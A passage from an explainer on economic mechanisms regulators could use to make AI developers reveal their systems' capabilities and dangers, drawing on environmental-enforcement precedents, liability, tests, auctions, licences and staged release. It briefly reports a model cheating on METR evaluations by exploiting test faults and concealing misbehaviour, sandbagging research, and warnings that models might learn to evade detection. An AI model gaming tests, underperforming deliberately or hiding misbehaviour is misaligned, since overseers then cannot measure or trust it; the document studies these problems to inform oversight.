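| Firms that confess | 0 | 300 |
| Inspections | 100 | 70 |
| Cost of inspections | $1 million | $700,000 |
| Fines collected, on average | $30 million | $30 million |

A guilty firm expects to pay $100,000 whether it confesses or hides, so the regulator can persuade it to confess by charging slightly less. Breaking the rule costs the firm as much as before, so deterrence does not change, but the regulator no longer needs to inspect the 300 firms that confess. A firm that dislikes risk has another reason to confess, because it pays a fixed amount instead of facing a 10% chance of losing $1 million.

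The regulator has to keep inspecting the other 700 firms even though it expects all of them to be innocent. If it stopped, guilty firms would have no reason to confess next time. If inspections sometimes fail an honest firm by mistake, every firm that pays the full fine will be innocent, because all the guilty ones have confessed. With a 5% error rate, the regulator would wrongly fine three or four firms.

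In this example, the regulator collects 300 small fines with confession instead of about 30 large ones without it, so confession saves money only if each fine costs less than about $1,100 to process.

The saving also depends on how the regulator finds violations. When the police are looking for a burglar, a confession ends the search. When they watch a road for speeding drivers, a few confessions save almost nothing, because the officers still have to watch everyone else. Kaplow and Shavell add that the discount for confessing should be smaller if the police already have substantial evidence against the person.

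### Why some firms keep quiet, or confess to something else

Some violators know that the regulator is unlikely to catch them. If a firm has only a 2% chance of paying the $1 million fine, hiding costs it $20,000 on average, so it will not pay $100,000 to confess. The regulator could reduce the fine for confessing to $20,000, but that would make breaking the rule cheaper for every firm. The firms that confess will therefore tend to be those that expected the regulator to catch them. A company that thought its violation was almost undetectable, as Volkswagen may have, would confess only if doing so cost it almost nothing.

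Firms can also confess to something less serious than what they did. Suppose the regulator charges $100,000 for confessing to illegal emissions and $10,000 for confessing to a missing form. A firm guilty of illegal emissions could admit only to the missing form, which would save it $90,000 if nobody inspected it and cost it another $990,000 if someone did.

To prevent this, Kaplow and Shavell require that the saving from the smaller confession not exceed the expected extra penalty. Here the regulator has to inspect at least 9.1% of the firms that confess to a missing form, compared with 10% of those that confess to nothing, so a minor confession should lower a firm's chance of inspection only slightly.

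### What American firms confessed to

The EPA adopted a version of this idea in 1995. Under its Audit Policy, a firm that finds a violation through its own checks, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The firm must find the violation independently of any government inspection. The EPA can still make the firm repay whatever it saved by breaking the rule.

Repayment preserves deterrence, but it may discourage the firms with the most to confess. In the example above, every firm that broke the rule saved more than $100,000, while hiding the violation cost it only $100,000 on average. None of these firms would confess if they had to repay all their savings. A firm that forgot to file a form has saved almost nothing, so it can confess at almost no cost.

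The record is consistent with this. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared violations that firms disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often involved failures to report than illegal emissions. This does not prove that the disclosing firms were hiding serious violations, because inspectors may concentrate on serious problems and ignore missing forms. The violations they find would then look worse even if every firm disclosed everything. The policy had also attracted only a tiny percentage of companies, according to a tip sheet from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

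A confession could still tell the regulator something useful about how a firm will behave later. In the working paper *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) studied facilities that had disclosed violations and committed to monitoring themselves. On average, these facilities went on to have fewer accidents and other abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. But the evidence for both effects was strong only among facilities that already had clean records. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude more generally that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better, and that the lighter enforcement they received was justified.

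The firms chose whether to disclose, so the policy may not have caused the improvement. A company that had just hired a capable environmental manager, for example, might both confess old violations and prevent new ones. A regulator that only wants to know which firms to inspect could still use a confession to identify a firm that was likely to improve. The uncertainty about cause matters more to a regulator that hopes to improve careless firms by persuading them to audit themselves. Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Sarah Stafford reported in 2011 that environmental audits had no significant effect on long-term compliance among hazardous-waste producers in Michigan, although they studied a different law and a longer period.

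Toffel and Short (2008) point out that a confession can distinguish good firms from bad ones only if it is too costly for bad firms to imitate. A larger discount on the fine brings in more confessions but makes them easier to imitate. If firms learn that disclosure leads to fewer inspections, a firm with a serious violation has more reason to confess to a minor one, such as a missing form.

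## Why is an AI system's capability harder to elicit than a cost?

The cost of closing a plant comes out of its owner's profit, so a regulator can design payments that make it profitable to report that cost honestly. An AI system's dangerous abilities mostly threaten people outside the company that built it. If a system could help criminals break into hospital networks, that ability lowers the company's profit only if someone makes the company pay for the damage, or discovers the ability and restricts the system.

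### Two developers that choose alike

Suppose two developers each have a new system ready for release. One system is dangerous and the other is safe, but only the developer of each system knows which it is. The regulator wants dangerous systems to go through six months of extra safety work first, a delay that would cost either developer $30 million. It offers a fast track, with immediate release for a fee, and a careful track, with the delay and no fee. Both developers choose the fast track if the fee is $20 million and the careful track if it is $40 million.

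No other menu, auction or questionnaire can do better if its outcome depends only on what the developers say. Let q(r) be the amount of constraint and t(r) the payment that follow from report r, and let k be what each unit of constraint costs either developer. For every report r,

dangerous developer's profit = t(r) − k·q(r) = safe developer's profit.

Both developers are maximising the same function, so any report that is best for one is also best for the other.

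The water firm's fixed cost likewise had no effect on its choices. In an auction, the proof also assumes that the two developers expect the same bids from their rivals. The regulator has one small loophole: if the fee is exactly $30 million, neither developer minds which track it takes, so the regulator could ask them to choose honestly. But it would have to know the exact cost of delay to set that fee, and the developers would gain nothing by complying.

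If a developer's managers care about the harm, the system's danger affects the developer's payoff, so the proof no longer applies. The regulator would still struggle to infer the danger from the developer's choice of track, because a very conscientious developer with a slightly dangerous system may choose the same track as a less conscientious one with a very dangerous system.

### Liability, tests and costs that rise with danger

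The regulator can separate the two developers by making each pay for the damage its system causes. Suppose the dangerous system has a 20% chance of causing $500 million of damage if it is released without the safety work, and no chance if the work is done first. If its developer had to pay for all the damage, the developer would expect to lose $100 million on the fast track. It would choose the careful track even if the fast track were free, while the safe developer would choose the fast track.

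Limited liability weakens this incentive. If the developer has only $120 million to lose, its expected payment falls to $24 million. If a court can also trace the damage to the developer only half the time, the expected payment falls to $12 million, and if it can do so only a quarter of the time, the payment falls to $6 million. Both problems are serious for AI, since the damage could exceed what any company owns, and attackers may use several companies' systems, which makes the damage harder to trace.

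If the regulator knew that delay cost exactly $30 million, even a small expected payment would separate safe developers from dangerous ones. With an expected payment of $6 million, any fee between $24 million and $30 million would work. But the cost of delay probably differs between companies too. Suppose it is spread evenly between $20 million and $40 million. A safe developer chooses the careful track if delay costs less than the fee, and a dangerous developer does so if delay costs less than the fee plus the expected payment.

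| Expected payment for a dangerous system ($ million) | Fee ($ million) | Dangerous developers on the careful track | Safe developers on the careful track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 27 | 65% | 35% |
| 12 | 24 | 80% | 20% |
| 24 | 18 | 100% | 0% |

If developers face no liability, their choice of track shows only how much they mind delay. Suppose instead that they face $6 million in liability and that half of them have dangerous systems. A regulator that sees a developer choose the careful track should then raise its estimate of the probability that the developer's system is dangerous from 50% to 65%.

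A test can separate developers of dangerous systems from developers of safe ones, as liability does. Suppose fast-track applicants must take a test, and failing it costs them $40 million. If 40% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones fail, the test costs developers of dangerous systems $12 million more on average. Once the regulator lowers the fee by $4 million to offset the test's average cost to developers of safe systems, the test separates the two groups just as well as $12 million of expected liability would. Unlike liability, the test comes before any damage, and a developer cannot escape it by going bankrupt. Its effect depends on how much more often dangerous systems fail than safe ones.

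The third possibility is that safety work costs more when a system is dangerous, perhaps because it has more abilities to block. This breaks the tie in the wrong direction. If the careful track costs a dangerous developer $50 million and a safe one $30 million, a $40 million fee for the fast track sends the safe developer to the careful track and the dangerous one to the fast track. No fee can reverse this, because putting the heavier constraint on the developer with the higher cost violates Archer and Tardos's condition. The regulator could learn which system was dangerous, but only by letting that system take the fast track. If the regulator used this information to impose restrictions later, the dangerous developer would expect that and choose differently.

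If safety work cost less for dangerous systems, a menu could sort developers the right way. Such a cost difference seems less likely, because a more capable system probably earns more per month on the market.

### Evidence that runs one way

Tests for dangerous abilities are much better at proving that an ability exists than that it doesn't. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI systems by having them attack simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest network so far, which had no planted way in. With their safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, both OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

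The successes show that the two newer models can break into this network without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret, because a model that fails might succeed with better support. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could all improve the results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI described even the successful results as showing the models' minimum capabilities.

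Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has some dangerous ability. The regulator's test detects the ability 60% of the time when the system has it, and never gives a false alarm. A positive result makes the regulator certain, but a negative result lowers the chance only to 29%. If the test detected the ability 90% of the time, a negative result would lower the chance to 9%. If the developer can ensure that the test never detects the ability, for example by giving the testers too little time or poor tools, a negative result leaves the chance at 50%.

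A low score might also mean that the system itself underperformed deliberately. In an exercise described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), evaluators could not reliably distinguish deliberate underperformance from inability.

This weakens the unravelling argument. Sellers of the best cars had certificates to show, but a developer whose system is harmless, which is the best news for the regulator, has no certificate that proves it. Developers with dangerous systems can therefore stay silent without standing out. A system can pass for less capable than it is, but not for more capable.

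### Two audiences that want different answers

Customers and investors pay more for a capable system, while a regulator may restrict one. In *Countervailing incentives in agency problems*, Lewis and Sappington (1989) studied parties that are tempted to overstate their private information in some circumstances and understate it in others. One example was the water firm with expensive equipment, whose two temptations roughly cancelled out.

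Suppose developers report capability on a scale from 0 to 10. Each reported point brings in $10 million of sales, and any report above 7 triggers safeguards that cost $25 million. Customers try the product before they buy, so a developer can understate its capability but cannot overstate it. A developer at 8 earns $55 million by being honest and $70 million by claiming 7. One at 9 earns $65 million by being honest, so it also claims 7. One at 10 reports honestly because that earns it $75 million. It would understate if higher reports brought no extra sales, or if the safeguards cost $40 million, since honesty would then earn it only $60 million.

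If customers and investors had to take the developer's word, and the safeguards cost $40 million, every developer would earn the most by claiming exactly 7. Weak developers would exaggerate to impress investors and strong ones would understate to avoid safeguards, so the regulator would get the same report from all of them and learn nothing. The temptations to exaggerate and to understate help the regulator only if they nearly balance for each developer, and the regulator can't assume that they do.

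The opposing temptations also have to apply to the same report, but a developer can demonstrate its system privately to a large customer while giving the regulator a cautious description. For some abilities, there is no opposing temptation. Many companies will pay for a system that finds security flaws in software, but hardly anyone will openly pay for one that can help make a biological weapon. Commercial pride may therefore lead a developer to disclose the first ability but not the second.

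### What the developer does not know

Plant owners were assumed to know their costs exactly, but AI developers may have to investigate what their own systems can do, and may not understand what they find. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, one of the largest developers, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusually good access, but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to read it.

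The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks, or standard AI tests, about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Both figures can be true, because a company's progress depends on more than how fast each employee works. But a regulator that asked only the employees would get a very different impression from one that looked at the test results.

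A payment rule can elicit at most a developer's opinion, which may be wrong. Incentives that depend on a system's danger therefore affect the developer only according to how dangerous it believes the system is. In the earlier liability example, a developer with $120 million to lose expected to pay $24 million because it knew that the chance of damage was 20%. If it mistakenly thought the chance was 5%, it would expect to pay only $6 million and might choose the fast track in good faith. A developer may also prefer not to investigate thoroughly if a bad result would bring restrictions.

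Much of the acceleration came from unreleased models, which customers and rivals could not test. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. This may well be true, but every developer has the same innocent reason for silence, as did the car sellers who had no certificate, so a reader cannot tell commercial secrecy from an attempt to hide a dangerous result.

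### A capability with three different scores

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, as the length of task that an AI system is expected to complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert would take. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours is expected to succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours.

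In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had tested before release. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or breaking a task's rules instead of solving the task as intended. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
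| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The first comes from METR's usual method, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this figure would put the model roughly level with an older rival, Claude Opus 4.6. If a law required safeguards for systems with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the first method and need safeguards under the other two. The right method depends on what the regulator wants to know. Cheating is weak evidence of whether a model can do an engineer's job, but breaking into a test's hidden files is relevant to whether it can break into other things.

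Other choices also affect METR's figures. METR (2026) calculated in March that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, would reduce Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that time horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low if METR's figures for how long the tasks take people were wrong by as much as people's times typically differ.

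Even an accurate time horizon is an uneven scale of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

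More recent measurements cover a wider range of work, and the results vary greatly by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates its AI agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring the training of new models, 35% for launching it, and 25% for writing code for running models. In the same month, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two of them led its index of general capability.

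A system's score also depends on whether it can write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called *chain of thought* (CoT). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's 50% time horizon without CoT at probably 15 to 40 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that could use CoT, had a time horizon of 11.3 hours even on METR's lowest estimate, although the two sets of tasks differ.

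A regulator could prevent developers from picking the most convenient figure by fixing the tasks, tools, budget and treatment of cheating in advance. But fixed tests wear out. In a model by Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*,

score = true quality + bias + (noise / validity of the test).

A test is most valid when its questions are about as hard as the best systems can manage. As systems improve, easy questions stop distinguishing between them, and some questions leak into training data. Repeating a test averages out the noise but not the bias, which a developer can influence by preparing its system for that test. METR faces the same difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also says in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

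### What developers can still report

Despite the proof about the two developers, a regulator can still learn what delay costs them. That cost affects their profits, so the regulator can elicit it with an auction like the one for the plants. It could then use tests, instead of bids, to decide which systems to delay because they are dangerous.

Developers can also report the limits of their security and the results of their tests. A regulator can check the reported security limits by hiring people to attempt a break-in, and the results by repeating some of the tests. Repeating a test will not show whether the developer chose the right one, but it makes inventing a result riskier.

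Some developers already report unwelcome results. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in the thezvi newsletter's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's top danger level. It also lists the model as the first OpenAI has released to reach "High" for AI self-improvement. AISI's tests support the cybersecurity rating, because the model broke into AISI's hardest network. Cybersecurity skill also attracts customers, so OpenAI's admission is weaker evidence of candour than it may seem, but a regulator that wants to know whether the model is dangerous can use the information whatever OpenAI's motive was.

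Trends in capability may be easier to check than levels of capability. In every variation of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time of METR's time horizons changed by less than 10%, although the time horizons themselves changed a great deal. A regulator could use the trend to predict roughly when the next generation of systems will need stricter tests, even if it can't say exactly how capable today's systems are. ErnestScribbler adds that the trend could still be biased if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

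METR's judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol also relied partly on information from OpenAI. METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI shared. OpenAI also gave METR reports of the model misbehaving inside the company, including attempts to conceal misbehaviour. METR took these reports as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would notice more serious problems. But it warned that if future models seemed to misbehave much less, they might only have learned to avoid detection, and that checking this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

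## Would the mechanisms proposed for AI regulation make developers reveal what they know?

Economists and computer scientists have begun to design mechanisms specifically for AI. Each deals with something that a developer knows and the regulator does not. Depending on the proposal, this may be how much the developer would gain from releasing its system, how often the system would pass a test, or how dangerous the developer believes it is. A mechanism can reveal one of these facts without revealing the others. Bids alone cannot reveal a danger that costs the developer nothing, so each proposal also depends on what the regulator can observe for itself.

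### A prize for the safer system

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an auction in which developers bid by spending money to make their systems comply with a standard, such as one for safety or fairness. Economists call this an *all-pay auction*, because losers don't get their money back. The regulator measures how well each system complies and bars those below a minimum. It then pairs the remaining systems at random and gives the developer of the more compliant one in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit.

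If there were only a minimum standard, developers would spend just enough to meet it. The premium gives them a reason to spend more. Let p be the cost of meeting the minimum, v the value of the premium to a particular developer, and F(v) the probability that a random rival values the premium at less than v. In equilibrium the developer spends

b(v) = p + v·F(v) − ∫ F(z) dz, with the integral running from 0 to v.

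Suppose that meeting the minimum costs $20 million, that every developer finds this worth paying, and that developers' values for the premium are spread evenly between $0 and $10 million. The formula then becomes 20 + v²/20, in millions of dollars. A developer that values the premium at $6 million spends $21.8 million and wins 60% of the time, so it gets $3.6 million on average for an extra $1.8 million, a net gain of $1.8 million. Spending $25 million would guarantee a win but reduce the net gain to $1 million.

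A regulator that saw a developer spend 21.8 could work out that the premium was worth 6 to the developer. That is private information, but it shows only how much the developer values the premium, not what its system can do.

Bornstein and colleagues simulated 100,000 developers. Compared with a bare minimum standard, the auction raised average spending by more than 20% and participation by more than 15%, with the largest gains when the minimum was neither very cheap nor very expensive to meet. They describe the first figure as a gain in compliance, but the simulation measures spending, and spending 20% more may not make a system 20% safer. The simulated developers also follow the equilibrium formula, so the figures show how large the effect would be if the theory were right. Participation rises partly because the auction offers developers more. In the simulation, the premium can be worth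 as much to a developer as releasing its system, and the regulator has to find something that valuable to give away.

The model also assumes that the regulator measures compliance correctly and that more spending always buys more compliance. Bornstein and colleagues tested the link between cost and compliance with image-recognition models that classify faces by gender. As they raised the minority group's share of the training photographs from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal errors between racial groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. A regulator can check for unequal errors with its own photographs, but it is harder to check for a dangerous ability that its tests may have missed. In that case, a developer might win the premium more cheaply by preparing its system for the test. So the auction can reward effort that the regulator can measure, but it doesn't make developers reveal what only they know.

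### Licences for developers who expect to pass

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, consider a regulator that can observe a system's behaviour on only a limited number of test questions. They assume the developer knows how often its system would pass, and they design licences that are profitable only if that rate is high enough.

Suppose a developer must pay a $90 million fee to enter the market, and a licence is worth $100 million if its system passes a test and nothing otherwise. A developer whose system passes 95% of the time expects $95 million from the licence and enters. One whose system passes 85% of the time expects $85 million and stays out. The regulator could not distinguish these systems by a single test result, since both would probably pass. It learns more from a developer's willingness to pay the fee, because paying is worthwhile only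 if the developer expects to pass more than 90% of the time.

A longer test allows a smaller fee. Singh and colleagues borrow a method from statistics in which the developer in effect bets on each answer. Suppose the fee and the licence's starting value are both $10 million. Each correct answer raises the licence's value by 5%, and each wrong answer cuts it by 45%. For a system that is right 90% of the time, these changes cancel out on average, because 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. After 20 independent questions, the licence is worth an average of $16.4 million to a developer whose system is right 95% of the time, and $6 million if the system is right 85% of the time. The developer can choose smaller stakes, but if its system is right 90% of the time or less, the most it can expect is to get its fee back.

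In one experiment, two simulated developers offered models that told land birds from waterbirds in photographs. Most waterbirds in the training photographs appeared against water, so a model trained in the ordinary way often relied on the background. The entry fee was 15 and the licence could be worth at most 250. A developer whose model relied less on the background reached the maximum, while one with an ordinary model could not recover its fee. However, the regulator had used the same ordinary model to define what it prohibited, and a regulator looking for an unfamiliar danger would have no such example.

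### Why a checklist can fail

Singh and colleagues also identify which rules such licences can enforce perfectly, so that every compliant developer enters and every non-compliant one stays out. They describe each system by the probabilities of its possible test results. Perfect enforcement is possible if and only if the set of non-compliant systems is closed and convex.

The set of non-compliant systems is convex if every random mixture of them is also non-compliant, and closed if it includes its boundary. A rule can therefore require a pass rate of more than 90%, but not of at least 90%. Any licence that was profitable at exactly 90% would also be profitable at a rate very slightly below it.

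Many checklists are not convex. Suppose the rule requires a system to pass more than 60% of the questions on each of two tests. One system passes 100% on the first test and 40% on the second, and another does the reverse. Neither complies, but a developer that owns both could send each question to one of them at random, with equal odds. The mixture would pass 70% on average on each test and satisfy the rule, although neither system has improved.

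A licence based on a single question cannot admit this mixture and keep both of its parts out. If the regulator draws the question from either test and sets the payment for each result in advance, the mixture's expected payment is the average of the two systems' expected payments. If neither system would recover the entry fee, the mixture can't either. The regulator must therefore either reject the mixture, which its rule allows, or admit at least one of the two systems, which its rule forbids.

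Singh and colleagues suggest two options. The first is to reject every system that a mixture of failing systems could match. In this example, a failing system can score at most 100% on one test and 60% on the other, an average of 80%, so the regulator would have to require an average above 80%. This would exclude every system that fails the checklist, but also one that meets it by scoring 75% on both tests. The second is to replace the checklist with a different requirement, such as a lower average. Requiring an average above 70% would admit the system that scores 75% on both tests, but also one that fails the checklist by scoring 100% on one and 45% on the other.

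A long test reduces this difficulty in practice. A regulator could ask 1,000 questions on each test and grant the $100 million licence only to systems that pass more than 65% of the questions on both. The mixture would almost always qualify, while its two parts almost never would. The regulator would still lose some compliant developers. For example, a developer whose system passes 62% of the questions on each test would not pay the fee, because it would almost certainly be refused a licence.

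For dangerous abilities, the greater weakness is that the developer bets on the test result rather than on whether the system is dangerous. A developer that knows its system will hide a dangerous ability from the test can confidently pay the fee. The licences can reveal what a developer expects from a test, but the regulator still has to find a test that detects the danger.

### An audit or full liability

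In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a newspaper article of March 2026, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer objects to rules that treat all developers alike when the regulator cannot observe their true costs, motives or daily behaviour. He proposes a menu of two tracks instead. A developer can get lighter rules in return for opening itself fully to a certified auditor, or it can keep its secrets and accept *strict liability*, which means paying for any harm its system causes even if it was careful.

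Like the menus for monopolies, this menu can work only if its terms cost one type of developer more than the other. Suppose the audit track costs every developer $2 million. On the liability track, a safe developer expects to pay $4 million in damages and a risky one $10 million. An audit fails a risky developer half the time and wrongly fails a safe one 5% of the time. The regulator fines any developer that fails. The table shows average costs in millions of dollars.

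| Fine | Audit track, safe developer | Audit track, risky developer | Choice of the safe developer (liability costs 4) | Choice of the risky developer (liability costs 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 7 | Audit | Audit |
| 20 | 3 | 12 | Audit | Liability |
| 30 | 3.5 | 17 | Audit | Liability |
| 50 | 4.5 | 27 | Liability | Liability |

The tracks separate the developers if the fine is between $16 million and $40 million, the same range as the fines for false reports.

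If audits exposed only 20% of risky developers, no fine would work. It would have to exceed $40 million to deter risky developers from choosing the audit track, but stay below $40 million to keep safe developers on it. The regulator could fix this by also charging $5 million for using the liability track. Any fine between $65 million and $140 million would then lead safe developers to choose the audit track and risky developers to choose the liability track. But the audit track would cost a safe developer at least $5.25 million on average, more than it would have expected to pay under liability alone.

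A regulator may impose a charge of this kind unintentionally. If it treats a developer's choice of liability as a warning and responds with restrictions that cost the developer $5 million, choosing liability costs a risky developer $15 million. With the original audits and a $20 million fine, that developer would move to the audit track, where it expects to pay $12 million. When the regulator sets the fine, it must therefore account for how it will use the information. Here, the fine would have to be more than $26 million to prevent the move.

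Some developers could not pay the damages. The expected payments of $4 million and $10 million might come from 4% and 10% chances of causing $100 million of harm. A developer with less than $100 million would then expect to pay less than these amounts.

| What the developer can pay ($ million) | Expected liability, safe | Expected liability, risky | Fines that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 4 | 10 | 16 to 40 |
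| 80 | 3.2 | 8 | 12 to 24 |
| 60 | 2.4 | 6 | None |
| 40 | 1.6 | 4 | None |

A safe developer that can pay only $40 million would rather accept liability than spend $2 million on the audit track, even if there were no fine. If the fine were below $4 million, a risky one would choose the audit track, so each would make the choice the regulator expected from the other. Requiring insurance could help, because the insurer would pay what the developer can't and would charge risky developers more if it could recognise them. But major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from their corporate policies.

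Even a rich developer's choice reveals only how risky it thinks its system is. The audit track at least gives the regulator a chance to discover that the developer was wrong, provided the auditor doesn't depend on the developer for future business, the way pollution auditors in Gujarat depended on the plants they audited.

### Trying the system on a few people first

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a scheme that does not need developers to report anything. In their model, neither the developer nor the regulator knows how much harm a system will do. Developers are sincerely more optimistic than the regulator, who can't observe how optimistic each developer is.

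Suppose a million people would each pay $10 to use a system. The regulator thinks the system is equally likely to cause no harm to others or $40 of harm per user. It therefore expects $20 of harm per user, so releasing the system to everyone would lose $10 million on average. But a trial might show that the system is harmless, in which case releasing it would be worth $10 million.

A larger trial does more expected harm but is more likely to settle the question. Suppose the chance of a clear result rises with the square root of the number of users, from 10% with 10,000 users to 50% with 250,000. By the regulator's estimates, the best trial has 62,500 users. Its 25% chance of a clear result gives an expected benefit of $1.25 million, against an expected cost of $625,000. If the result is unclear, the regulator keeps the system off the market.

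An optimistic developer will not run this trial just because it is liable for the actual damage. If it is 90% sure its system is harmless, it expects to earn $10 per user and pay $4 per user in damages, so it releases the system to everyone at once.

The regulator could instead charge the developer before the trial for the harm it expects, $20 per user. The developer would then lose $10 on each trial user, and would run a trial only to find out whether it could sell the system later. The number of trial users it wants would depend on how optimistic it is.

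| Tax per trial user | Trial chosen by a developer that is 50% sure the system is harmless | Trial chosen by a developer that is 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 62,500 users | 202,500 users |
| $28 | About 19,000 users | 62,500 users |

A more optimistic developer needs a higher tax. If the regulator asked developers for their beliefs and set their taxes accordingly, all of them would claim to be pessimists. With a single tax for everyone, some trials would be too large and others too small.

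Guerreiro and colleagues propose limiting the number of users directly. The regulator allows a trial with at most 62,500 users and charges no tax. Each trial user brings the developer $10, so the developer fills all the places whatever it believes. The regulator then uses the results to decide whether to allow a full release. In their model, this achieves the best possible outcome as judged by the regulator's own beliefs, and it beats any tax proportional to the number of users. A tax that confiscated all the revenue of any developer with a different trial size would work just as well, but it would in effect be a limit too.

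Staged release also works under limited liability. If developers never have to pay more than they earn, they will ignore some of the damage they might be liable for, but they still can't exceed the number of users the regulator allows.

The trial proposed by Guerreiro and colleagues produces new information for both the developer and the regulator. They don't intend it to reveal what developers already know. If a developer has private evidence that its system is harmful, the scheme doesn't reward it for coming forward, and it can run the full trial and hope that the harm doesn't show. The regulator also ignores any favorable evidence the developer has. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability can work better when developers know much more than the regulator, the two sides mostly agree about the risk, and courts can make developers pay.

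The trial also has to be able to reveal the harm. If one user in ten million would use the system to build a weapon, a trial with 62,500 users has only a 0.6% chance of including such a person. And the regulator must be able to withdraw the system afterwards. If a developer publishes its system's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the regulator has to allow or forbid the release using only what it believes beforehand.

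Some developers stage their releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues mention Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which in April 2026 gave only a restricted group access to the AI system Claude Mythos while the company gathered information about the risks. In their model, an unregulated developer may also run a trial. But because others bear most of the harm, the developer tends to make the trial too large and to release systems that the regulator would withdraw.

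### A limit that ignores what developers say

A regulator may want to intervene before there is a finished system to test. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a developer that privately learns about a technology's benefits and harms while developing it. The regulator does not know what the developer will learn or how quickly, so it wants the rule with the best guaranteed result, however the developer's learning turns out.

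The best rule charges a fixed fee for taking part, leaves further development untaxed up to a limit, and bans development beyond it. For AI, Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that the level of development could be the size of a model, measured by the computation used to train it.

Suppose each unit of development earns the developer $1 million if the technology is beneficial and loses it $1 million if the technology is harmful. The regulator counts the same gains and losses, but if the technology is harmful, it also counts damage to others of $(l²/20) million after l units. Both initially believe there is a 60% chance that the technology is beneficial. The developer then expects to gain $200,000 per unit and would never choose to stop. The regulator's expected result, before any fee, rises to $0.5 million at 5 units, falls back to zero at 10, and is a loss of $40 million at 50.

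A tax on each unit can stop development too early or fail to stop it at all. With a tax of $300,000 per unit, a developer that still thinks the chance is 60% doesn't start, although the regulator would want it to develop 5 units. But if private evidence raises its estimate to 70%, the developer expects to gain $400,000 per unit before tax and keeps developing indefinitely. A regulator with the same evidence would want it to stop after about 13 units.

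Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule would set the limit at 10 units and the fee at $2 million, which is what the developer expects, when it signs up, to gain from 10 units. The regulator values the fee as well as the technology's effects, so it sets a higher limit than the 5 units it would choose without a fee. The regulator can expect at least $2 million in total, whatever the developer later learns.

The developer can't recover the fee whether it stops or continues, so the fee doesn't affect when it stops. If the developer discovers that the technology is harmful, it gives up to avoid further losses. The regulator would want it to give up too, because in the model the regulator never wants more development than the developer does.

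The limit protects the regulator from a developer that is only slightly too optimistic. Many technologies go wrong rarely but severely, so each stage without a disaster makes the developer a little more confident. In the worst case, the developer is always just confident enough to continue, while a regulator with the same evidence would want to stop. Without a limit, or with only a fixed tax per unit, the regulator's expected loss can grow indefinitely.

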